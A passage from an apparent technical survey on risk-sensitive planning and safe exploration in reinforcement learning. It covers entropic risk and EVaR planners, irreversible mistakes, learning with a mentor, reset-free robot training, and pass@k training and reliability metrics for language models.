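Howard and Matheson introduced this approach in *Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (1972). Taking θ ln W gives the entropic risk measure. In the breakdown example, a planner with a scale of 50 refuses the gamble both before and after a breakdown, and one with a scale of 100 accepts it both times.

Any expected utility of the total cost is time-consistent if the states record the running total. With exponential utility, the planner doesn't need that total, just as it doesn't with expected cost. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier proof that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of the total, only the entropic measure has a recursion like the one for expected return. The mean and the worst case are included as limits of the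 entropic measure. Nested measures have a recursion too, but they also depend on when the planner receives information.

### Two kinds of discounting

A discount factor γ can either shrink later costs or represent a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends after each step. Moldovan and Abbeel note that the two versions give the same expected total but can differ when the planner is risk-averse.

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* compares discounting with random termination in a process that costs 0.2 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The discounted costs always add up to 2, so there is no risk and the entropic measure is 2 at any scale. If the process instead has a 10% chance of ending after each step, its mean total cost is also 2, but some runs last a long time. The entropic measure is then about 6.1 at a scale of 2, and infinite below a scale of about 1.9, because the weight on long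 runs grows faster than their probability falls. A discount factor is therefore a poor substitute for a real chance of termination when the objective is risk-averse.

Discounting future costs also makes the planner accept more risk at later steps. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) gives a recursion for discounted costs that uses a different risk level at each step, which amounts to a scale of θ/γʰ after h steps. Suppose θ is 50 and γ is 0.95. The planner refuses the gamble if it is offered immediately or after one step, but plans to accept it after two steps, when the scale has risen to about 55. If the planner treats each step as the start of a new problem, however, the scale returns to 50 and it refuses the gamble again.

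When the process ends at a random time, the best entropic policy uses the same rule at every step, provided its value is finite. This is also true for entropic value at risk (EVaR), so the resulting policies are easy to interpret. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* gives the example of a gambler who has a 68% chance of winning each double-or-nothing bet and must stop at 7 units. At an EVaR setting of 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately. At 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time and quits if left with only 1, which gives about a 91% chance of reaching 7 when starting from 4. At 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and ends with either 7 units or nothing.

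### Objectives without a shortcut

Backward induction fails for many other objectives, including those that penalise variance. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a planner must pay 10 or can choose between paying 10 and paying nothing. Paying nothing when possible gives a mean cost of 5 and a variance of 25. Always paying 10 gives a mean of 10 and no variance. A planner that minimises the mean plus β times the variance will therefore choose to pay 10 if β is above 0.2. If the forced payment were zero instead of 10, it would choose to pay nothing. Its best action after one result depends on what it would have paid after the other, so it cannot solve the two cases separately, as backward induction does.

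Moldovan and Abbeel cite proofs that planning with the mean and variance, or with a percentile, is NP-hard in general. The percentile result comes from work on planners that are unsure of the transition probabilities. When those probabilities are known, a planner can handle percentiles by tracking the running total, but the number of possible totals can double at every step. For example, if the planner can either avoid or incur a penalty at each step, and the penalty starts at 1 and doubles each time, there are over a billion possible totals after 30 steps.

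To avoid this, many researchers have used a procedure from 2015 that replaces the running total with a risk level between 0 and 1. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that for CVaR this procedure can miss the best plan, no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

The procedure uses the fact that CVaR is the worst mean over a set of altered probabilities. We can imagine an opponent who chooses these probabilities by dividing a limited amount of bad luck among the next states. Each state's share sets the risk level there. For a fixed policy, the procedure gives the correct CVaR. But to find the best policy, a planner has to choose before the opponent divides the bad luck. The procedure lets the planner choose afterwards, so it can overestimate what the planner can achieve.

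Hau and colleagues give a one-step counterexample. The probabilities used here reproduce its values. The planner wants the highest mean over the worst half of results and starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first state it receives 10. In the second it can take 0 or accept a gamble that gains 100 with 60% probability and loses 50 otherwise. Taking 0 gives a worst-half mean of 0, and gambling gives −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the procedure returns 4. At the risk level it assigns to the second state, the gamble and the certain 0 have equal values, so the planner might well choose the gamble.

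Researchers had applied the procedure to motion planning for automated vehicles, among other tasks. It remains correct for evaluating the CVaR of a fixed plan. A similar procedure for EVaR is wrong even for evaluating a fixed plan. Hau and colleagues found a corrected version that works for percentiles. The flaw does not affect methods that record the running total.

### Why caution does not fit into ordinary rewards

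Designers generally cannot avoid special planning methods by writing risk aversion into the reward for each step, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If two reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must equal the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. So no choice of step rewards can produce a return that is a logarithm, power, exponential or quadratic utility of the original return.

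Suppose a robot delivers two parcels worth 10 points each, and its utility is the square root of its total points. The first delivery adds about 3.2 to its utility and the second adds about 1.3. But an ordinary reward function must give both deliveries the same reward if the state and action are the same, however many points the robot already has.

Adding the running total to the state removes this obstacle. The reward for each step can then be the utility of the new total minus the utility of the old one, and without discounting these rewards add up to the utility of the final total. The logarithmic rewards for compounding wealth worked similarly, because wealth was part of the state. Skalse and Abate mention that tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible history, are another exception.

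Skalse and Abate's theorem is about ranking every sequence correctly, and a designer may need less than that. They also show that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. But a designer would need to know the right cautious policy before writing such a reward, and finding that policy is usually the problem the designer is trying to solve.

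### Moldovan and Abbeel's planner

Moldovan and Abbeel's method for EVaR relies on exponential utility being easy to plan with. For a setting δ, it looks for the scale θ that minimises

f(θ) + θ ln(1/δ),

where f(θ) is the lowest entropic cost that any policy can achieve at that scale. Backward induction gives f(θ) for one scale at a time. Finding the best scale is harder, because the expression may have many local minima.

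The algorithm first calculates the lowest worst-case cost and the lowest expected cost, which are the limits of f for very small and very large scales. It then tries scales of 1, 10, 100 and 1, 0.1, 0.01, and so on in both directions, until f is close to each limit. Next, it repeatedly tests a scale between the best one so far and the next larger one, and stops when f changes by less than a chosen precision. Moldovan and Abbeel prove a bound on how fast f can change, which limits the number of scales the algorithm needs to test. In the worst case, doubling the precision doubles the work, but the planner can reuse the values of f for other settings of δ.

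EVaR is not time-consistent either. The algorithm picks the scale that is best from the starting state, and a new search partway through the plan might pick a different one. To carry out the original plan, a planner should therefore keep the original scale.

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on a grid where reaching the goal earns 35 points, hitting a trap loses 35, and any other move loses 1. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 93% and in each of the seven other directions with probability 1%. As δ falls, the planner takes longer routes that stay further from the traps. The method needed 97 rounds of planning with exponential utility to cover 14 settings.

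At δ = 0, where only the worst case counts, the planner moved at random. Any action might lead to a trap, so all actions had the same worst case. But the planner found a sensible route even when δ was one in ten billion. Planning for the worst case can therefore fail by ignoring differences in probability, as well as by being too cautious.

The larger test was the flight-planning problem behind the trip from Shreveport to Puerto Rico. It has 124,791 state-action pairs and is based on US flight records from February 2011. In each state, the traveller is at an airport with a flight about to leave, and can take it or wait. A traveller who misses a connection can rebook on any route at no charge.

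The plan with the lowest expected travel time leaves 1 hour and 40 minutes to change planes in Dallas. At δ = 0.2, the traveller reaches Dallas over three hours earlier and takes the same flights from there. At δ = 0.1 and below, the route goes through Dallas, New Orleans and New York. This is the cautious plan described earlier, whose 99% guarantee comes from setting δ to 0.01. In this example the worst case differs between plans, and optimizing for it gives the same cautious itinerary.

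Across 500 random pairs of airports and 15 settings, the algorithm took about ten times as long on average as ordinary planning for expected cost. For many trips, the extra computation made little difference. In a sample of 200 pairs, the algorithm found only two distinct plans across all the settings for 72 of them. For 41 of those 72, one of the airports had only one or two flights a day, so there were few alternatives. Moldovan and Abbeel add that airlines already allow enough time for most connections, since they have to rebook passengers who miss them.

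### Finding all the cautious plans at once

Marthe and colleagues developed a method that finds the best entropic policy for every scale within a chosen range. A small change in the scale usually leaves the best policy unchanged, so there are only finitely many policies to find. At each scale, the algorithm compares the best action with its alternatives to work out how far it can change the scale before the best policy might change. In one test, the method took up to 15 times fewer evaluations than checking evenly spaced scales.

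The planner can then judge each policy on the list by the intended measure. Marthe and colleagues tested this on a shop that can hold ten items and decides how many to order in each of ten periods. The algorithm found 20 policies. The table shows how often the return fell below a quarter or a half of the best expected return, and the mean of the worst 5% of returns.

| How the planner chooses | Runs per million below a quarter | Runs per million below a half | Mean of worst 5% |
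|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the entropic list | 13 | 3,260 | 32.54 |
| Exponential bound or EVaR | 23 | 3,280 | 32.28 |
| Expected return | 111 | 5,730 | 31.45 |
| Measure applied afresh at each step | 1,540 | 1,000,000 | 30.00 |
| True optimum, with running total | 0.6 | 785 | not reported |

Searching the list made very bad runs about a ninth as common as they were under expected return. But a planner that recorded the running total could make them 20 times rarer still. Marthe and colleagues say that this gap can be insignificant in tasks with few rewards along the way. On the worst 5% of runs, choosing by EVaR did almost as well as searching the whole list, which supports Moldovan and Abbeel's approach. Reapplying the measure at each step did worse than ignoring risk, and when the target was half the best mean, the resulting policy missed it every time.

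### Large problems and endless tasks

Some problems have too many states for backward induction to cover. *Monte Carlo tree search* simulates possible futures from the current state and runs more simulations of actions that look promising. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues replaced the average cost in this method with the entropic measure and proved that the result converges to the best entropic value as the number of simulations grows.

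A more cautious planner needs more simulations. For a single decision, the paper's bound on the error is proportional to e^(2R/θ)/√n, where n is the number of simulations and costs lie between −R and R. If R is 100, halving the scale θ from 100 to 50 requires about 55 times as many simulations for the same guarantee. This is because rare disasters dominate a cautious planner's calculation, and simulations seldom include them. For example, if the planner runs 30 simulations of the gamble with a 2% chance of costing 100, there is a 55% chance that none of them includes the loss, and the planner then values the gamble at only 5.

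Santos and colleagues, whose three-room robot example appeared earlier, used this search on tasks where the score depends on how often the robot visits each state. The planner has to include past visits in the state, which creates far too many states to list. In one task, a robot should spend its time evenly across a 10-by-10 grid but can get stuck on difficult ground. Lower scores are better. Over 128 runs, a nearly risk-neutral planner had an average score of 0.167 and a worst score of 0.93. A very cautious planner avoided the difficult squares, which improved the worst score to 0.48 but worsened the average to 0.30.

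In another task, an agent had to bring back two resources while avoiding enemies. The most cautious version was never defeated, but in 82% of runs it brought back either nothing or only the less important resource.

In tasks with no end, the planner must also choose which total reward to measure. Rojas and Lee argue that a risk measure of the total reward up to a fixed step ignores everything after that step, and that a measure with no final step would need unlimited memory. They also reject nested measures, because they think time consistency prevents new observations from changing how risky an option looks. Their objection to a fixed final step is sound, but their objection to nested measures is not. Expected cost is time-consistent, and it still changes whenever a planner learns something relevant. Time consistency only rules out preferring one plan today when the other will look at least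 as good tomorrow, whatever the planner learns.

Rojas and Lee's alternative, which averages the risk of individual steps over time, does let a learner respond to change. In one experiment, they changed the reward distributions of the blue and red worlds while an agent was learning to maximise the CVaR of its reward per step. Over ten runs, the agent kept adapting and found whichever world had the better CVaR at the time.

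## Learning when mistakes are permanent

Unlike the planners discussed so far, a learner doesn't start out knowing the odds of each action's outcomes. It has to find them out, usually by trying actions and recording what happens. Researchers often judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, a learner whose regret equals the square root of the number of steps loses 100 points in 10,000 steps and 1,000 points in a million, so its average loss per step keeps shrinking. *Linear* regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the average loss never disappears.

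### Why optimism needs a way back

Many standard methods assume that the learner will take every action in every state infinitely often and can reach every state from every other. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) consider these assumptions reasonable in virtual environments, where restarting is always possible, but not where some states are dangerous.

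These methods are often optimistic about anything they have not tried. The well-known R-max algorithm, for example, adds a bonus as large as the highest possible reward to every poorly known action. The learner therefore tries the action, and if the result is bad, it lowers its estimate and continues.

Suppose the delivery robot knows a route that earns 80 points, and each of ten untried routes would wreck it. If each replacement deducts 500 points, trying all ten loses 5,800 points, including the missed deliveries. That averages 5.8 points per trip over 1,000 trips and 0.58 over 10,000. If nobody can replace the robot, the first bad route loses 80 points on every remaining trip, so the average loss over those trips stays at 80 however long the planned run.

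*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observes that most exploration algorithms depend on an environment in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The paper calls such an environment ergodic, while earlier sections called it a communicating process. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) adds that most learning methods with performance guarantees either assume no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training.

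### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small problem to show why some such assumption is necessary. A learner has two actions. One leads to Heaven, which gives 1 point at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives none. The learner cannot leave either place, and it does not know which action leads where.

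Suppose the learner takes the first action with probability p. If that action leads to Heaven, the expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1). If the second action leads to Heaven, the expected regret is p(T − 1). These two add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds. Learning faster would not help, because the first useful observation comes after the only choice that matters. If the learner could restart, it could try each action once and lose only one episode's reward.

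This rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but a learner with a prior belief can still maximise expected reward. Suppose it has 100 steps and a familiar action that earns 0.6 points a step. A new action earns either 1 point a step or nothing, with equal probability, and the first try reveals which.

| After trying the new action | Expected total if it tries | Expected total if it never tries |
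|---|---|---|
| The learner can never switch back | 50 | 60 |
| The learner can switch back after one step | 79.7 | 60 |

The learner should refuse the new action in the first case and try it in the second. If it knew the new action's reward in advance, it could expect 80 points even if it could not switch back. It is therefore cautious because it doesn't know the reward and can't undo its choice. It is not averse to spread in the possible rewards, and if the familiar action's reward were only 0.4, it would accept an even chance of earning nothing forever.

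### When a trapped learner counts as successful

Some definitions of regret hide this problem by comparing the learner with the reference policy only in the states the learner visits. Once the learner is in Hell, every action gives zero reward, so it does as well as any policy could from there, and its regret over 1,000 steps is zero under such a definition. Plaut and colleagues instead run the reference policy separately from the same starting state, which makes the regret 999.

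A related standard, *asymptotic optimality*, also measures the learner's performance from wherever it has ended up, so past disasters don't count against it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that learners which meet this standard must keep trying everything, unless they can count on near-maximal rewards forever. Every conceivable event then eventually happens or becomes inaccessible to the learner. Since one such event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

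Sharma and colleagues define two scores for robots that learn without resets. *Continuing* evaluation measures the average reward over the robot's lifetime, so a permanent mistake counts. *Deployment* evaluation measures how well the learned policy would do from a fresh start, and ignores what happened during practice. A cleaning robot that ruins its practice room could score well on deployment evaluation. That score is fair if a company will install the policy in other robots, but misleading if the robot has to keep working in the room it ruined.

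### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel limit exploration to plans that will probably let the learner return home. The learner starts with a probability for each way the environment might work. A plan is *δ-safe* if a learner recalled at a random moment has at least probability δ of getting home. Among these plans, the learner chooses the one with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for exploring. This puts a chance constraint on getting stranded, but the learner is still risk-neutral about reward when choosing among safe plans.

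A learner needs more than a list of safe places, because small risks accumulate over repeated visits. A tunnel with a 2% chance of collapse each time it is entered may be acceptable once, but a learner that enters it fifty times has only a 36% chance of surviving. The learner also needs to know which way leads back, not just that one exists. If two tunnels look identical, and one leads home while the other is a dead end with no way out, the learner has only an even chance of returning.

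The learner also cannot replace its belief with average odds. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently jammed. A planner that gave every push the average 50% chance of opening the gate would put the chance of ten failures in a row at about one in a thousand. The actual chance is one half, because every push fails if the gate is jammed.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar result for planners that know only the average next state. If gusts push a robot a metre left or right off a narrow bridge, its average next position is still the middle of the bridge. Such a planner cannot avoid irreversible outcomes, even though the paper measures only its expected time to the goal. It needs better predictions, which a risk-averse objective would not provide.

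Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It rejects some safe plans but never accepts an unsafe one, provided the agent's belief is right. They tested the method on grids where an agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. In one case, moving east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back. The method estimated the 20% risk of having no way back as 40%, so the agent moved east only when the required safety level was 60% or lower.

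They also simulated a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using satellite measurements of the terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The score was the reduction in *entropy*, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the heights on the map.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
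|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much, though it needed roughly three to seven times as much computation per step. The rover learned most at the 70% level, so more caution was not always better. A version that imposed the 98% requirement using average odds did as badly as the unrestricted rover.

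The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current position as the new home. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately, so small risks can add up over a long journey. The algorithm also needs a reasonable prior belief, which the satellite data supplied here.

Mitta and colleagues also consider how much evidence supports an estimate of danger. Their learner can see which nearby states are unsafe and counts how often each action leads to each state. Suppose two actions each have an estimated 10% chance of disaster, one based on the equivalent of 10 observations and the other on 1,000. Cantelli's inequality, which they use, gives 95% confidence that the first risk is below about 49% and the second below about 14%. The learner can then refuse the first action and allow the second.

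This goes beyond maximising expected reward, because the estimated chance of disaster on the next try is the same for both. But the extra caution is a response to poorly known odds, and the learner still maximises expected discounted reward among the actions it allows.

### Asking for help

Heaven or Hell becomes easy if the learner can ask someone which action to take. Plaut and colleagues study a learner with no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment. At any step, it can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, so the aim is to match the mentor, who need not be perfect.

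The goal is for both regret and the number of questions to grow sublinearly with the number of steps, so that the learner's average performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), showed how to avoid catastrophe with a mentor but left open whether a learner could also earn high reward.

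The learner must be able to apply an answer to similar situations, since it may never see the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from one state in another causes harm at most proportional to the distance between the states. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should usually hold for a 3.1-millimetre one.

The proof has three steps, called *reductions* because each turns one problem into another:

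1. Start with an ordinary algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every prediction. Let it see the answer only on a random sample of k out of T steps. Its expected number of errors rises by a factor of at most T/k compared with running it for k steps with full feedback.
2. Add a check for unfamiliar situations. The learner follows the predicted action only if the mentor chose that same action in a nearby state. Otherwise, it asks. Any remaining error happens close to a state where the action was right, so it can do only limited harm.
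3. Show that avoiding catastrophe in this way also leads to high reward. If the learner departs irreversibly from the mentor's path, it loses at most one point on each remaining step. The expected loss is therefore at most about T times the total chance of such a departure, and is sublinear if that chance shrinks as T grows.

The third step relies on the guarantee covering every kind of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption, including ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would have. Avoiding crashes alone would not be enough, since a car that never leaves the garage avoids every crash but never reaches its destination.

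For states described by n numbers, the limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). The following figures omit constants and logarithms, so they show only how quickly the limits improve.

| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Limit as a share of a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10 thousand |
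| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |

For almost every situation, the learner needs an answer to a similar one, and the number of answers required grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem is of little use for estimating practical training times. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations.

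Kosoy had earlier proved a guarantee for a finite set of possible environments, each with finitely many states. In that setting, the learner can eventually do better than its mentor, provided the mentor never makes a fatal mistake and sometimes takes the best action.

### Choosing not to act

For cases where no mentor is available, Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a learner that can abstain instead. In each round, it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L points for each unit of distance from that situation.

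Their first theorem shows that the learner cannot begin by simply trying the policy. Suppose the distances from the familiar situation have an infinite mean, as the prizes do in the St Petersburg game. If committing at distance d gives a reward of 1 − Ld, a learner that always commits in the first round has an expected reward of 1 minus L times the mean distance, which is negative infinity. No later gains can make up for this. The same argument applies if the learner commits in the first round with any fixed positive probability.

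The second theorem shows that caution cannot always succeed either. Suppose there are T rounds and every situation lies at distance T. Committing always yields 1 point in one possible world and 1 − LT in the other. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the learner gains 1 point or loses 999.

If the two worlds are equally likely, a learner that ever commits has an expected regret of at least 999/2, because its first commitment comes before it has any evidence. A learner that always abstains misses 1,000 points in the good world, for an expected regret of 500. Regret is therefore linear either way. (The last line of the printed proof gives a bound of zero for a learner that always abstains, but comparing the two cases directly gives the stated result.)

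Liaw and Plaut then give an algorithm for situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It abstains whenever the distance exceeds the natural logarithm of T. It divides the region within this distance into small cells and commits in each one until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. Their paper calls for pessimism under uncertainty, but the algorithm is optimistic about untried cells inside this region, where a mistake is tolerable, and is pessimistic only outside it.

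Apart from logarithms and constants, the expected regret is at most about T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus T times the chance that a situation lies outside the region. Both terms are sublinear for any fixed distribution, though the second can shrink slowly relative to T. For example, if the chance of exceeding a distance d is 1/d, the learner still abstains in about 7% of a million rounds just because the situation is too unfamiliar. The first term again gets closer to linear as the dimension n grows. The algorithm also requires L and the noise level of the rewards as inputs.

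With more rounds to come, this learner takes larger risks, since the trusted region grows with T. The delivery robot did the opposite and took the safe route while many trips remained, because a lost robot earns nothing more. A bad commitment by this learner subtracts a fixed amount of reward and leaves later rounds intact. Both the learner and the robot compare expected gains with expected losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired if T is large enough, and suggest traps as an alternative model.

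### Robot learning without manual resets

Roboticists have tried to reduce the need for manual resets by teaching robots to undo their own actions. *Leave no Trace* trains one policy for the task and another for returning to the start. Before each action, the second policy estimates how well it could return afterward, and it takes control if the estimate is too low. A person resets the robot only after several failed attempts to return.

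In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and got more reward. But the return policy's estimates of which states are dangerous can be wrong early in training, so the method still relies on someone to rescue the robot while it learns.

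Learning can still depend heavily on outside resets. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) took two large robot policies, pre-trained to turn images and instructions into movements, and trained them further on simulated pick-and-place tasks. One policy succeeded 65% of the time with a reset after every task, 37% with a reset every four tasks, and 0% with a reset every 32, as objects drifted out of reach and the robot had nothing to learn from.

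Training the robot to put objects back did no better than the scheduled resets alone. Putting objects back was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and the robot could strand objects while practising. A simple script that forced a reset whenever an object was off the table or out of reach raised the other policy's success from 14% to 64%. The script still did best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets, but it relied on exact object positions, which only the simulator could supply.

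Policies trained with a reset every four tasks also handled cluttered tables better than those trained with a reset after every task. For one policy, the success rate with overlapping objects rose from 55% to 64%.

Even when a robot can undo its own work, practice takes time. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured this on a home-built arm with two fixed policies, one placing a cube in a tray and the other taking it out. Over 51 minutes, failed attempts took 27% of the working time when the robot kept trying, and 36% when it asked for help after two failures in a row. The difference was not statistically significant. Retrying straight after a failed placement worked 8 times out of 13, so there was little reason to call a person. Most of the extra human time was spent on cubes the robot had knocked out of reach.

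Engineers can also automate the reset without having the robot learn it. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents use scripted movements to reset the scene, sometimes directly to the start of the hardest part of the task, such as inserting a pin.

Another approach is to choose each task to suit the scene the last one left. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Find Something You Can't Do*, using a real robot arm and eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, 21 of them because an object had landed in an awkward position, 7 because objects were hard to separate, and 2 because an object was out of reach.

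Fang and colleagues attribute these interventions mainly to positions that the training data covered poorly, so a more skilled arm might not have needed many of them. A learned reset can reverse a change only if the robot has the means and the skill to do so. More training can provide the skill, but a robot that breaks a glass while learning to wash it still has no way to repair it.

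## Retries, copies and shared risks

Repetition can come from retries and copies as well as from one agent acting repeatedly. A program can attempt a problem many times before anyone uses its answer, and a company can run thousands of copies of one machine at once. In these cases, how much risk is worth taking depends on which results count and who receives them.

### Keeping the best attempt

Suppose one plan always scores 60, while another scores 100 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. For a single attempt, the expected scores are 60 and 20. If attempts are independent and carry no penalty, and only the best score counts, the risky plan's expected score after k attempts is 100 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ), which is about 59 for four attempts and 67 for five.

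A planner that can switch plans between attempts needs only two. It tries the risky plan first and takes the sure 60 if that fails, for an expected score of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. With five attempts, four risky ones followed by the safe one give about 84. The delivery robot in the crowd took the safe route first and left the direct route until the end, because a failure ended its whole series instead of using up one attempt, as it does here. If each risky attempt deducts points, another one is worthwhile as long as the deduction is less than 8, since it has a one in five chance of raising the score from 60 to 100.

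A planner that can restart without penalty may therefore do better by taking more risk than it would if it were maximising the expected score of one attempt. It doesn't need to prefer risk, because it is still maximising the expected score it keeps. In Buchak's formula, keeping the best of k attempts corresponds to the risk function r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives uncertain improvements more weight than their probability, whereas p² gives them less.

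All this assumes that the planner can tell which attempt is best. Suppose a checker passes every success but also one failure in ten, and the planner keeps the first attempt that passes. Only 71% of the attempts that pass are successes, so the expected score cannot exceed 71, however many attempts the planner makes. With five attempts it is 58, which is worse than the guaranteed 60.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

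### Training for one success in many

Automatic tests can check a computer program or a numerical answer, so developers often let a language model try such problems several times. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained models to maximise this measure directly. They illustrated the effect on risk with an aiming task. The reward rises with the square of the distance reached, up to a distance of 1, and is zero beyond that. Each shot lands near the point aimed at, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one shot, the best aim is about 0.86, which overshoots about 8% of the time. With more shots, the best aim moves closer to the edge, because one shot that lands just short of the edge makes up for several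 that overshoot.

They then trained Gemma 2, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Training it to succeed within eight attempts instead of one raised its eight-attempt success rate from 37.1% to 42.6%, but lowered its single-attempt success rate from 22.2% to 20.7%.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss comes from conflicts between problems, since one set of model parameters has to serve them all. On a single pass-or-fail problem the two aims agree, because anything that raises the chance of success on one attempt also raises the chance of at least one success in eight. Training for pass@k multiplies the influence of each problem by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. With k = 8, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of about 3.8, and one it solves 80% of the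 time gets about 0.0001.

Suppose an update raises the success rate on the hard problem from 10% to 15% and lowers it on the easy one from 80% to 60%. The average success rate for a single attempt falls from 45% to 37.5%, but the average chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 78% to 86%. The update helps a user who has eight attempts and a reliable checker. Barakat and colleagues point out that many users don't have these, because time and money are limited or because nothing can check the answer. Walder and Karkhanis reduce the drop in single-attempt success by lowering k, the number of attempts the model is trained for, during training.

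### Success every time

A customer who asks a software agent to change a booking needs that attempt to succeed. For someone who relies on an agent k times, the relevant measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this chance is pᵏ, which corresponds to the kind of cautious risk function Buchak uses.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its results for three of the models show the effect of repeating the same question.

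| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% |

If Flash-Lite had an independent 68.7% chance on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in four attempts 99% of the time and all four times only 22% of the time. The actual figures are much closer together because the model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others. Retries barely help GPT-6.2 Astra, since almost all its failures are on questions it gets wrong every time.

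Small changes to a question matter more. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and under the strictest score a model must answer every variant in a group correctly four times. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of the groups, and the five best models averaged 85.8%. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one variant, so success on three versions of a task is weak evidence about the fourth. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had got wrong, so these results don't give failure rates for everyday questions.

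### Many copies at once

A company with 10,000 delivery robots gets as many trials in a day as one robot gets in 27 years. In the version of the icy ramp where a fall loses only that day's parcel, carrying on over the ice earns an average of 0.2 points a day more than turning back, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. If the robots' results are independent, the fleet gains an average of 2,000 points a day with a standard deviation of about 230, so the company will practically always earn more by carrying on.

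But the company may not bear the losses. If it has sold the robots to 10,000 separate owners, about 1,000 of them will get no delivery that day, and the fleet's good average doesn't help them. The company could take on these losses by compensating owners whose robots fall, as an insurer would.

Robots in the same town also tend to meet ice on the same days, which limits how much averaging can reduce the risk, as with linked bets. If every pair of results has a correlation r of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 0.32 times that of a single robot. The fleet's daily gain still averages 2,000 points, but its standard deviation is now about 7,200. N linked robots reduce risk only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, which is about ten for 10,000 robots and r = 0.1.

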